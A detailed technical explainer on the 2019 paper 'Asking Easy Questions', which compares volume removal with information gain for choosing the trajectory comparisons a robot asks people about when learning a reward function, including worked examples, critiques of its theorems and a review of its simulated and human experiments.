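# "Asking Easy Questions" (Bıyık et al., 2019): choosing comparisons that people can answer when learning a reward function

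## The problem: which comparisons should a robot ask about?

*Asking Easy Questions* is a paper by Erdem Bıyık, Malayandi Palan, Nicholas Landolfi, Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University, presented at the 2019 Conference on Robot Learning. It is about robots that learn what a person wants by showing two or more possible behaviours and asking which is best. A popular method was to ask the question whose answer the robot could least predict. Bıyık and his colleagues point out that the person may find such a question just as hard to answer, since the answer is also unpredictable when two behaviours are almost the same. They propose choosing each question by information gain, which is the amount the robot can expect to learn from the answer. Their main claim is that people find these questions easier and that the robot learns faster as a result.

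### Why comparisons

The paper's example is a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Users differ on how far its arm should stay from obstacles, how fast it should move, and whether it should take precautions in case it drops a plate, so the manufacturer cannot settle these choices in advance. The robot has to learn a reward function for its particular user, which is a rule that scores behaviours by how well they match what that person wants.

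Engineers can try to write the rule by hand, but it is easy to get wrong. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) cites two examples from simulation. A robot meant to slide a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for keeping up a high speed learned to spin in circles.

Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function from a person's demonstration of the task. Demonstrating is awkward on a robot arm with many joints, because the person usually steers it with a controller that has fewer degrees of freedom than the arm. Even a skilled demonstration can mislead, because people may not want a robot to behave as they do. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2021), the journal article that extends the 2019 paper, cites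 evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore had people compare behaviours instead. Someone who cannot steer the arm through a good motion can still watch two motions and say which was better. But each answer carries little information. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration reveals what the person would do at every time step, whereas a comparison reveals only which option they preferred. People will not answer thousands of questions about plates, so how well the robot learns what they want depends heavily on which questions it asks.

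### The robot's model of the person

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete behaviour of the robot, from its starting state through all its actions. The designers choose a list of measurable properties of a trajectory, its features Φ(ξ), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ)

The robot only has to learn the weights ω, which measure how much the person cares about each feature. Suppose the features are speed and clearance from obstacles, and a cautious user's weights are −0.6 and 0.8. A trajectory with speed 2 and clearance 1 then has a reward of −0.4, and one with speed 1 and clearance 2 has a reward of 1.0, so the user prefers the second by 1.4.

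A query Q is a set of K trajectories, usually two, from which the person picks a favourite. People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, so the robot needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer for a person with given weights. Bıyık and colleagues use the standard softmax model:

P(the person picks ξₖ) = exp(R(ξₖ)) / (the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all ξ in Q)

With two options, the chance that the person picks the better one depends only on the gap in reward between them. The person picks it 95% of the time when the gap is 3, but when the gap is 0.2 this falls to 55%, barely better than guessing.

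The robot keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and updates it after each answer q by Bayes' rule:

P(ω | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) · P(ω)

In words, the robot multiplies the probability of each candidate ω by the chance that a person with those weights would have given this answer, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Take a robot that considers only two candidates equally likely, a user who likes fast motion and a user who likes slow motion. It shows a fast and a slow trajectory that differ by 3 in reward for either user, in opposite directions. If the person picks the fast one, the robot's belief in the fast-liking user rises from 50% to 95%. Had the gap been 0.2, the same answer would have raised it only to 55%. (A real belief covers a continuous range of weights, and the robot approximates it with a large number of random samples.)

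Ideally the robot would plan its whole series of questions in advance, including what to ask after each possible answer. But ten questions with two options each already allow 1,024 different sequences of answers, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Bıyık and colleagues, like earlier researchers, therefore use a greedy procedure. The robot finds the best single query under its current belief, asks it, updates the belief and repeats. The remaining question is how to score a single query.

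### Volume removal

The scores in this field all build on a measure of unpredictability. The most common is entropy, which for answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits because its result is certain. A choice between two trajectories also has two possible outcomes, so the robot can learn at most 1 bit from it.

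The rule that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017 is volume removal. "Volume" here means the total probability in the robot's belief before the rescaling step of the update. When the robot multiplies each candidate's probability by a number below 1, some of the total disappears, and the rule selects the query for which the expected loss is largest. Let p_q be the robot's predicted probability of answer q, averaged over its belief. If the person gives that answer, the volume shrinks from 1 to p_q, so the loss is 1 − p_q. Weighting each loss by the probability of its answer gives

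score = Σ p_q (1 − p_q) = 1 − Σ p_q²

For two options, the score is 0.5 when the robot predicts a 50/50 split, 0.18 when it predicts 90/10, and 0 when it is sure of the answer. Like entropy, the score is highest when the robot considers every answer equally likely.

Earlier papers wrote the rule a little differently. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, calculate the volume lost under each of the two possible answers and maximise the smaller loss. For pairs with exact probabilities, both versions rank all queries in the same order, because both rise steadily as the predicted split approaches 50/50. Bıyık covers this equivalence in a separate appendix.

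Like a good question in a guessing game, a comparison is appealing when half of the candidate weights predict one answer and half predict the other, because either answer then counts against half of the candidates.

### Two faults

A 50/50 prediction can also arise when the answer would teach the robot nothing. Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice. Every candidate user is then indifferent, so the robot predicts an even split and the score is 0.5, the highest a pair can reach. Bıyık and colleagues prove this for any number of options in their Theorem 1. The squares of K probabilities that sum to 1 must add up to at least 1/K, so no query can score above 1 − 1/K, and a query made of K identical trajectories scores exactly that. The answer removes volume by shrinking every candidate's probability by the same factor, so rescaling restores the belief to what it was before.

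"Asking Easy Questions" (2019) calls the trivial query "the" global solution, but other queries can reach the same maximum. The 2021 journal article corrects this to "a" global solution.

This fault also undercuts a guarantee that had supported the rule. Sadigh and colleagues had proved that greedy selection can fall only so far behind the best possible strategy. As Bıyık states the bound, a greedy robot that asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best strategy removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. To come within 5%, it needs about three times as many questions. But a robot that showed only identical pairs would halve the volume with every answer, and no strategy could remove more in expectation. Bıyık and colleagues concede in the journal article that the guarantee gives little information about learning.

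The second fault is that volume removal can choose options that differ only slightly. In the paper's example, the household robot is learning how fast it should move, and its belief is uniform between 0 and 10 m/s. Volume removal leads it to split the range in half, perhaps by asking whether the user would rather have it reach for the plate at 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, which hardly anyone could answer. A choice between 2 and 8 m/s splits the range at the same point and is far easier to answer, but it gets the same score.

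The table shows the volume removal scores of three queries for the two candidate users from before, first when the robot considers both users equally likely and then when it assigns 70% probability to the fast-liking one.

| Reward gap between the trajectories | Chance that the user picks their own favourite | Score, belief 50/50 | Score, belief 70/30 | Belief in the fast-liking user after the answer "fast", starting from 50% |
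|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.500 | 0.499 | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.500 | 0.434 | 95% |

When the robot's belief is even, the three queries tie, although only the last one is of much use. Bıyık and colleagues make the same point with a general example, in which a query that leaves every possible user torn scores as well as one that every possible user can answer with near certainty. Once the belief leans to one side, the less useful queries score higher. A clear question loses points because its answer is now somewhat predictable, while making the two trajectories more alike pushes the prediction back towards 50/50 whatever the robot believes. This probably helps to explain why volume removal often presents people with very similar trajectories, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh later remarked in *APReL*, which describes a software library for these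 methods.

The published proof of Theorem 1 contains a small error. It squares each answer's probability under each candidate and then averages over the belief. The rule's definition implies averaging first and then squaring, and both the paper's formula for computing the rule and the scores above use that order. The theorem still holds because the bound of 1 − 1/K applies in either order, but the second example would change. Under the proof's version, with an even belief, the query with a gap of 3 would score 0.09 and the query with a gap of 0.2 would score 0.495, so the two would not tie.

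### Why the rule worked anyway

In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that this rule reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively. This is surprising, because a rule whose highest-scoring question is worthless should fail at once.

Bıyık and colleagues attribute the rule's success to the optimiser's failure to maximise the score. The robot searches for a pair of trajectories by adjusting the actions in both, step by step, to raise the score. The score has many separate peaks, and the search stops at whichever one it climbs, called a local optimum. Most searches never reach the pair of identical trajectories, and the pairs they find instead may be more informative.

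A shortcut in the earlier work may be a second reason. To save computing time, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the softmax probability with a simpler expression, which is 1 for the option with the higher reward and exp(−gap) for the other. Palan and colleagues use the same expression and refer to the 2017 paper for the details. Two identical trajectories then each get a "probability" of 1, so neither answer removes any volume and the query scores 0. If the software uses this expression to score queries as well as to update the belief, it ranks the queries in the table correctly. With an even belief and the 2018 form of the rule, the gap of 3 scores 0.48, the gap of 0.2 scores 0.09 and the identical pair scores 0. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because its proof requires the probabilities of the answers to sum to 1.

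A few months before the 2019 paper, Palan and colleagues had also attributed bad questions to these local optima. They thought that when a robot had a complicated range of movement, the search could get stuck on two uninformative trajectories. They kept the rule but added the person's own demonstration to each query as another option, so that at least one trajectory would be reasonably close to what the person wanted. Palan, Landolfi and Sadigh then worked with Bıyık and Losey to replace the score with information gain.

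## The theory: why information gain favours questions people can answer

The information gain of a query is how many bits of uncertainty about the weights ω the robot can expect the answer to remove. A pair of identical options scores zero, and pairs that are hard to tell apart score low, even though the formula has no separate term for difficulty.

### Two ways to write the same quantity

Write H for entropy. The robot's uncertainty about the weights is H(ω) before the query and H(ω | q) after the answer q. The robot does not know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages over the answers that its belief predicts:

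information gain = H(ω) − average over q of H(ω | q)

The robot in the earlier example considers a fast-liking and a slow-liking user equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it asks about a pair with a reward gap of 3, either answer moves its belief to 95/5, which has an entropy of 0.28 bits. The robot therefore gains 0.72 bits from the query.

Bayes' rule gives another way to reach this number. An answer multiplies the probability of each candidate ω by P(q | ω) / P(q), and the information gain is the average logarithm of that factor. Splitting the logarithm into its two parts gives the form on which Bıyık and colleagues build their argument:

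information gain = H(q) − average over ω of H(q | ω)

H(q) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, given its whole belief. The term subtracted from it is the human's uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the robot knew the person's weights. For the pair with a gap of 3, the robot predicts a 50/50 split, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Either user would pick their own favourite 95% of the time, so the human's uncertainty is 0.28 bits. The difference is 0.72 bits, as before.

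The subtraction explains why hard queries score low on information gain. An answer can be unpredictable because the robot does not know what the person wants, in which case the robot learns from it. It can also be unpredictable because the person is wavering between two similar options, in which case it is close to a coin toss. Volume removal counts both kinds of unpredictability equally, whereas information gain counts only the first. In the 2021 journal article, Bıyık and colleagues stress that ease is therefore not a "heuristic addition" to the method. "Easy" here means easy according to the softmax choice model, which may not match what people find easy.

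The rewriting also makes the score cheap to compute. Calculating H(ω | q) directly would require a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate query. In their simulations Bıyık and colleagues choose from 500,000 pairs, so each question would take a million updates. With the other form, the robot draws M samples of ω from its current belief and uses them for all the pairs:

information gain ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_ω P(q | Q, ω) · log₂( P(q | Q, ω) / p_q )

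Here p_q is the average of P(q | Q, ω) over the M samples. For a query with K options, information gain and volume removal both use the same K × M choice probabilities, so their computing time grows at the same rate. Volume removal averages and squares these probabilities, where information gain takes logarithms.

### Where the criterion came from

The criterion Bıyık and colleagues use comes from Bayesian experimental design, the study of which measurements to take when resources are limited. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) credit the idea of minimising uncertainty about the unknown parameters to Lindley (1956), and cite MacKay (1992) among those who used it directly to choose data. They then derive the form with two uncertainties and name it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. The name fits because the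 best query is one for which each candidate confidently predicts an answer but the candidates disagree.

Houlsby and colleagues had also described the fault that later appeared in volume removal. It affects maximum entropy sampling, an older rule that picks the measurement with the least predictable result. The rule is harmless when every measurement is equally noisy, because the noise then doesn't affect the choice. In classification, it can lead a learner to keep asking about borderline cases, where the labels are mostly noise. Bıyık and colleagues cite the 2011 paper as work "outside of preference-based learning", although it has a section that applies the method to pairwise preferences.

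*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) had already used information gain in reward learning. It had a simulated designer choose between candidate reward functions rather than trajectories, and selected each set of options with the two-term formula. The paper notes that the robot's uncertainty alone would favour queries with noisy answers, and that the second term penalises queries that would leave the user unsure on average. "Asking Easy Questions" does not cite this work. Its main contributions are the diagnosis of the problem with volume removal, the use of information gain to choose pairs of robot trajectories, and the tests of whether people find the resulting questions easier.

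### Four queries compared

An example with two features shows how the two uncertainties interact. Suppose that all users value safety equally, but half like speed and half dislike it. Their weights on speed and safety are (1, 1) and (−1, 1) respectively. The table scores four pairs of trajectories and describes each pair by how much the first trajectory exceeds the second in speed and in safety.

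| Difference in (speed, safety) | Chance of picking the first: likes speed / dislikes speed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Human's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% / 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0) | 55% / 45% | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | 95% / 5% | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| (0, 3) | 95% / 95% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.09 |

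The first three pairs still tie under volume removal, but information gain scores the pair with a large difference in speed about a hundred times higher than the pair with a small one. The pair that differs only in safety is just as easy to answer, but both groups answer it alike, so the robot learns nothing about which group the user belongs to. Both methods give this pair a low score.

Information gain can also be higher for the harder of two questions. Suppose the robot can only show trajectories that differ by 1.5 in speed. If they are equally safe, the human's uncertainty is 0.69 bits and the query gains 0.31. If the faster one is also safer by 3, the human's uncertainty falls to 0.39 bits, because both groups now lean towards it. But the robot can also predict the answer more easily, so the gain drops to 0.07. Making a question easier increases information gain only if it makes the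 answer more informative. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may sometimes want easier questions than information gain selects, and suggest giving the human's uncertainty a larger weight or penalising queries that are hard to interpret.

### Letting people answer "About Equal"

Someone who sees no real difference between two trajectories still has to pick one under the softmax model. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a third answer, "About Equal", using a choice model that builds on work by Krishnan from 1977. Let g be the reward of ξ₁ minus the reward of ξ₂, and let δ be a threshold that they call the minimum perceivable difference. Then

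P(ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g))

P(ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))

P("About Equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(ξ₁) · P(ξ₂)

The three probabilities sum to 1, and setting δ to 0 removes the third answer and restores the softmax model. The threshold is soft, so when the gap equals δ, the person picks the better trajectory half the time. With δ = 1, the value in the paper's simulations, a person shown two identical trajectories answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. When the gap is 3, they pick the better one 88% of the time, answer "About Equal" 10% and pick the worse one 2%.

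The formula for information gain stays the same, except that the sums now run over three answers. A pair of identical options still provides no information. For the two groups above, the pair that differs by 3 in speed provides 0.77 bits instead of 0.72.

Bıyık and colleagues write that the extra answer also stops the identical pair from being a global optimum of volume removal. This is true for δ = 1, where the identical pair scores 0.642 and the maximum for three answers is 0.667. But volume removal still ranks the identical pair above the clear choice between speeds, which scores 0.586. The claim fails when the threshold δ is ln 2 (about 0.69), because all three answers to an identical pair then have a probability of one third and the pair reaches the maximum again.

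People probably differ in how large a gap must be before they notice it, so the appendix of the 2019 paper lets the robot learn δ along with ω. The main version scores a query by how much the answer would reveal about ω given δ, averaged over the possible values of δ. This is slow because it needs a new set of ω samples for each sampled δ. A faster version scores the information about ω and δ together, but the robot may then ask questions that help it learn δ rather than ω. Bıyık and colleagues used the faster version in their simulations.

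Houlsby and colleagues had already proposed another way to handle a parameter that affects the answers but is of no interest in itself. They average it out of the answer probabilities before calculating either uncertainty. If δ were averaged out this way, the score would measure only what the robot learns about ω while δ remains unknown, which seems closer to the robot's actual situation.

### The claim that greedy selection is near-optimal

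In Theorem 2, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that greedy selection has the same bound for information gain that Sadigh and colleagues had proved for volume removal. A greedy robot would gain at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence of questions if it asked about three times as many, chose them from a finite set, and had negligible sampling errors. The proof uses the fact that information gain is submodular. Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the conclusion two years later.

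A small example shows what went wrong. Suppose there are four equally likely users, each of whom cares about only one of four features. Their labels are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where a is the first digit and b is the second, so learning the weights means learning two fair bits. The trajectories differ so much on every feature that each user's answers are practically certain. The robot has three queries.

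| Query | Users who prefer ξ₁ | Users who prefer ξ₂ | What the answer reveals | Gain if asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00, 01 | 10, 11 | a | 1 bit |
| 1 | 00, 10, 11 | 01 | b if a = 0; if a = 1, the answer is always ξ₁ | 0.811 bits |
| 2 | 00, 01, 10 | 11 | b if a = 1; if a = 0, the answer is always ξ₁ | 0.811 bits |

Submodularity means diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) defines it as the condition that adding an item to a set helps at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first. Information gain meets this condition when each answer depends only on ω. Query 1 gives 0.811 bits on its own. After Query 0, it gives 1 bit if a = 0 and nothing if a = 1, which averages 0.5 bits. If an objective is submodular and adding an item never lowers it, a 1978 result guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about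 63%, of what the best set of the same size achieves.

That guarantee applies to a list of queries written down in advance, but the robot hears each answer before it chooses the next query. Golovin and Krause proved a matching guarantee for this situation, but it requires a stronger property called adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected benefit of a query must never increase as answers come in, whatever those answers are. Information gain does not have this property, because the value of Query 1 rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit once the robot has learned that a = 0.

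Volume removal does not have this problem, because it works with the belief before rescaling. Query 1 removes 0.375 of the volume if the robot asks it first. If the robot has already learned that a = 0, half of the volume is gone and Query 1 removes only 0.25. Using the belief before rescaling makes volume removal a poor measure of learning, but it also gives the method a guarantee.

In the journal article, Bıyık and colleagues concede that information gain offers no such guarantee, since it is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". Greedy selection may still work well, but this proof does not support it. Other results are mixed. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, note that when answers contain no errors, greedy information gain is equivalent to a rule with a proven bound. To identify the truth, that rule needs on average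 at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many queries as the best strategy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. For a thousand equally likely candidates, the bound is about eight times as many.

Greedy information gain can do worse when answers contain errors. Golovin and colleagues treat each candidate combined with each possible pattern of errors as a separate hypothesis, though the learner only has to find the right candidate. They show that in some of these problems greedy information gain needs on the order of n / log n times as many queries as the best strategy, where n is the number of hypotheses. They attribute this to queries that are far more useful together than separately. They also assume that errors persist, so asking a question again gives the same wrong answer, whereas Bıyık and colleagues assume that each answer is independent given the weights. The result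 therefore does not apply directly to the 2019 paper, but it was a reason to be cautious about general claims for greedy information gain. The paper cites it only as an example of earlier work with information gain.

*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves a more favourable result, that the greedy rule comes close to the maximum even with persistent noise if the hypotheses remain sufficiently separable. It also gives examples in which the separation is too small and the rule fails to find informative tests. Nobody seems to have shown whether the hypotheses are separable enough when a robot learns from trajectory comparisons.

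### When to stop asking

Every question takes up the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost c(Q) and have the robot maximise information gain minus cost. The cost may reflect how long the answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the query is to interpret. Information gain is measured in bits, so the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

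According to Theorem 3 in "Asking Easy Questions", the robot should stop if and only if the best available query has a negative net value. One direction is sound, because asking a query that is worth at least its cost and then stopping is no worse in expectation than stopping now. The other direction is that when no single query is worth its cost, no series of queries is either. To prove it, Bıyık and colleagues write the total gain of a series as the gain of the first query, plus the gain of the second given the first answer, and so on. By submodularity, they argue, each of these gains is at most what the same query would gain if the robot asked it now. Since no query is worth its cost now, they conclude that the series isn't either.

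The argument holds for a series of queries that the robot fixes in advance, but not when the choice of a later query depends on an earlier answer. The four users provide a counterexample. Suppose Query 0 has a cost of 1.05 and Queries 1 and 2 have a cost of 0.85 each. Query 0 then has a net value of 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, and the other two each have a net value of 0.811 − 0.85 = −0.039. Since all three values are negative, the robot following the rule stops without asking anything.

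Suppose the robot asks Query 0 anyway, and follows it with Query 1 if a = 0 or Query 2 if a = 1. It always gains 2 bits at a total cost of 1.90, a net value of 0.10. If it had to commit to Queries 0 and 1 beforehand, it would gain only 1.5 bits at the same cost, a net value of −0.40, as the proof implies. The net value is positive in the first case only because the robot chooses the second query after hearing the first answer.

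The loss can be much larger than a tenth of a bit. Suppose users fall into eight equally common groups, and three queries costing 1.05 each can identify a user's group. Within each group, users differ in ten further bits. The robot can learn each bit with a query that costs 0.5 but is uninformative for the other seven groups. Before the robot knows the group, such a query gains only 0.34 bits, so the rule again stops immediately. A robot that first identified the group and then asked the ten relevant questions would gain 13 bits at a total cost of 8.15.

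The rule can stop too early, but it never continues when stopping at once would be better. It is unclear how often it stops too early with real robots. The error requires questions that become worth asking only after others have been answered, and a robot with a large pool of varied queries that take little effort to answer may seldom depend on such questions. In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues found that the rule stopped close to the best point. The journal article drops the guarantee for greedy selection because information gain is not adaptive submodular, but it repeats Theorem 3 with the same proof.

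## The 2019 experiments: simulated users and people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on simulated users and on people. They chose the simulated users' reward weights, so they could measure how close the robot's estimate came to the true weights. Nobody knows a real person's weights, but people can say whether a question was easy and whether they like what the robot learned.

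### Four tasks and 100 simulated users

| Task | What the robot controls | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | An abstract system with three control inputs | The system's six state variables |
| Driver | The steering and acceleration of a simulated car, near one other car | Closeness to a lane centre, deviation from a set speed, alignment with the road, closeness to the other car |
| Tosser | Two joints of a simulated robot that tosses a capsule-shaped object towards baskets | Distance forward, maximum height, number of flips, final closeness to the nearest basket |
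| Fetch | The gripper of a simulated robot arm that reaches for a goal near an obstacle | Closeness to the goal, the table and the obstacle, and average speed |

Most of the closeness features fall off exponentially with distance. In Fetch, closeness to the obstacle is the average of e^(−d) over the trajectory, where d is the distance to the obstacle. Increasing d from 0 to 1 lowers e^(−d) by 0.63, but increasing it from 2 to 3 lowers it by only 0.09. Bıyık and colleagues rescaled the features to have a variance of 1 under random actions, so that no feature would dominate because of its units.

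The main test used 100 simulated users, each defined by a weight vector of length 1 drawn in a random direction. Each user answered with the probabilities given by the choice model. The robot was given the choice model but not the weights, and it began with a uniform belief over all weight vectors of length 1 or less.

To save time, Bıyık et al. generated 500,000 pairs of trajectories from random actions and had the robot score all of them before each question. This exhaustive search always found the highest-scoring pair in the pool, so volume removal no longer benefited from an optimiser that got stuck on a lower-scoring pair that made a better question. But two random trajectories are almost never identical, so the pool also kept volume removal from its worst possible question, a choice between two identical trajectories.

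The result does not seem to depend on the pool. In the appendix, Bıyık and colleagues repeated the comparison on the linear system, Driver and Tosser, searching over all possible actions instead of the pool, and information gain again did better. They left out Fetch because each of its trajectories has 19 successive control inputs, which made the search too slow.

### The alignment value

The alignment value measures how well the robot's belief matches the user's true weights ω*. The robot draws M = 100 samples of ω from its belief and averages their cosine similarity with ω*:

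m = (1/M) Σ (ω*·ω) / (‖ω*‖ ‖ω‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cautious user from the first section has weights of −0.6 on speed and 0.8 on clearance. A sample of (−0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to these weights, and a sample of (0, 1), which ignores speed, has a similarity of 0.8. If the belief contained only these two samples in equal parts, the alignment value would be the average, 0.88. Before the first question, the samples point in every direction, so the value is about 0.

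The measure ignores the length of the weight vector. Doubling all of a user's weights makes their answers more consistent under the softmax model, but it doesn't change which trajectories they prefer. The measure also doesn't directly show how well the robot would do the task. Slightly wrong weights may still lead it to the user's favourite trajectory, or to a quite different one.

### How quickly the robot learned

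Information gain raised the alignment value faster than volume removal in all four tasks, with and without the "About Equal" option. Most of the standard errors are too small to see on the plots in the 2021 journal article, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The "About Equal" option helped both methods, and helped volume removal a great deal. Bıyık and colleagues say this is because a pair of identical trajectories no longer gets the highest score. That cannot be the whole explanation in this experiment, because the pool would hardly ever contain such a pair.

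The change in the scores of other pairs may matter more. When the robot considers the user equally likely to prefer high or low speed, volume removal no longer gives near ties and clear choices the same score. With δ = 1, the score is highest when the reward gap is about 1.3, because each of the three answers then has a probability of about a third. The rule therefore somewhat disfavors near ties, although it still scores very clear choices too low.

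The third answer, "About Equal", could speed up learning because it prevents wrong answers or because it is itself informative. To separate the two effects, Bıyık and colleagues ran a version in which the robot ignored every "About Equal" answer and removed that pair from the pool. This slowed learning in Driver, Tosser and Fetch but made very little difference in the linear system. In the three robot tasks, the robot therefore learned something from being told that two trajectories were about equally good.

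In these runs, the robot knew the user's threshold δ. In another test, each of 100 simulated users had a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 2, and the robot knew only that the threshold was not negative. Using information gain, the robot learned more slowly than when it knew the threshold, but still faster than when users had to pick one of the two trajectories.

### Wrong answers

A simulated user answers wrongly when they pick the trajectory with the lower reward under their own weights. The table shows the average number of wrong answers per run, and each cell lists volume removal first, then information gain. The last column shows the number of "About Equal" answers when users had that option.

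| Task | Wrong answers, no "About Equal" option | Wrong answers, with the option | "About Equal" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 6.0 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 1.1 | 11.4 / 6.3 |
| Driver | 5.3 / 3.5 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 11.0 / 9.0 |
| Tosser | 5.6 / 3.3 | 2.0 / 1.3 | 10.7 / 8.8 |
| Fetch | 5.1 / 3.5 | 2.1 / 1.6 | 11.3 / 9.1 |

Without the "About Equal" option, information gain reduced the total number of wrong answers per run by 53% in the linear system and by 31% to 41% in the other tasks. With the option, the difference in the three robot tasks was less than one wrong answer per run.

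Users gave fewer wrong answers with both methods when they could say "About Equal". The choice model guarantees a drop even if the robot asks the same questions, so the drop does not show that the questions became easier. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, the chance of a wrong answer is 27% without the option and 12% with it, because some users who would have guessed wrong now say "About Equal" instead. The number of "About Equal" answers is a better sign of difficulty here, and it was also lower for information gain in every task.

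The difference between the methods was largest early in a run, which Bıyık and colleagues think is why information gain learned faster. The timing also fits the formula. At the start, the robot's candidates differ widely, so it can find pairs for which they predict different answers but which any particular user could answer with confidence. Once the candidates are nearly alike, they predict nearly the same answers, so if the robot still cannot predict the answer to a pair, the user is probably unsure about it too.

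The 2019 paper briefly mentions that information gain was only "slightly better than uniformly random querying" at producing easy questions. Volume removal tends to pick near ties, whereas two random trajectories usually differ by a fair amount, so much of the improvement in the table probably comes from avoiding a problem that volume removal creates. Random questions could still teach the robot less, but the paper's main learning comparison is between information gain and volume removal. The journal article repeats the wrong-answer results but drops the remark about random querying.

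The simulations also give information gain an advantage it would not have in real use. Both methods use the choice model to update the belief, but only information gain uses it to estimate how hard a question is. The simulated users answered according to the same model, so these estimates were exactly right. Their preferences also depended only on the features the robot used. The experiment is good evidence that information gain works better when its assumptions hold, but it can't show how much of the advantage would remain if they didn't. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the model limits the method, and suggest learning a separate model for each user.

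The advantage of asking easy questions also depends on how noisy the user's answers are. If the features are uncorrelated, two random trajectories typically differ in reward by between 1 and 1.5, and a simulated user would choose wrongly roughly 18% to 27% of the time. A more decisive user would find most pairs easy, so avoiding hard ones would help less. The main simulations used only one setting for the length of the weight vector and the randomness of the answers, so they don't show how the advantage changes with noise.

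### The stopping test

The stopping rule from the previous section tells the robot to quit when no question is worth its cost. To test it, Bıyık and colleagues needed a cost, and they chose one that makes confusing questions expensive. Let Ψ be the difference between the features of the two trajectories, and let i* be the feature that differs most. Then

c(Q) = ε − |Ψ_i*| + (the largest |Ψ_j| among the other features)

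Here ε is a constant that sets the baseline cost of a question. If two trajectories differ by 3 in speed and by 0.5 in clearance, the question costs ε − 2.5, and the person can answer it by thinking mostly about speed. If the trajectories differ by 3 in speed and by 2.8 in clearance, the person has to weigh speed against clearance, and the cost rises to ε − 0.2.

This cost is separate from the human's uncertainty in the information gain formula. A person may find two trajectories very different in value and still struggle to see what the robot is asking about. The cost function is meant to capture this difficulty, but neither the simulations nor the study with people tested whether users find questions with a lower cost easier to interpret.

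The formula subtracts a difference in features from a number of bits, and the relative scale of the two is arbitrary. A question with two answers can provide at most 1 bit, while one feature can exceed the others by several units. The difference in features may therefore affect the robot's choice of question more than the information does.

Bıyık and colleagues chose ε using 100 simulated users. For each user, they found the first point at which three consecutive alignment values lay within 0.02 of each other, which they took as a sign that learning had levelled off. They recorded the ε that would make the value of the best remaining question zero at that point, averaged these ε values across users, and tested the average on 100 new users.

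The measure of success was the running total of information gain minus cost. In all four tasks, the robot stopped when this total was close to its maximum. The stopping rule did similarly well when every question had the same cost ε, which meant the robot stopped once no question offered more than ε bits.

This is evidence that the rule can find a good stopping point along the robot's own series of questions. It doesn't address the counterexamples to Theorem 3, in which a different series would have been worth more. Tuning ε also relies on the alignment value, which can't be computed without the user's true weights. A designer could tune ε on simulated users and then apply it to real ones, but the experiment doesn't test whether the tuned value would work for real users.

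### The study with people

Fifteen people took part in the simulated Driver and Tosser experiments, and twelve took part in one with a physical Fetch robot. The physical robot made simpler movements than the simulated one. It went directly to its final position instead of following 19 separate inputs, and speed was no longer a feature in the reward function.

Participants first ranked the features, which Bıyık and colleagues had described in plain language. They then answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. The questions came in random order, and participants did not know which method had chosen each one. They had to pick one of the two trajectories because the study did not include an "About Equal" answer.

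After each question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). They gave higher ratings to the questions chosen by information gain in all three tasks (p < 0.005). This is the most direct evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because it comes from people's own judgements and does not depend on the choice model being right.

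Participants also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not distinguish, and information gain produced fewer. The difference was statistically significant in Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005) but not in Fetch, which had the fewest participants.

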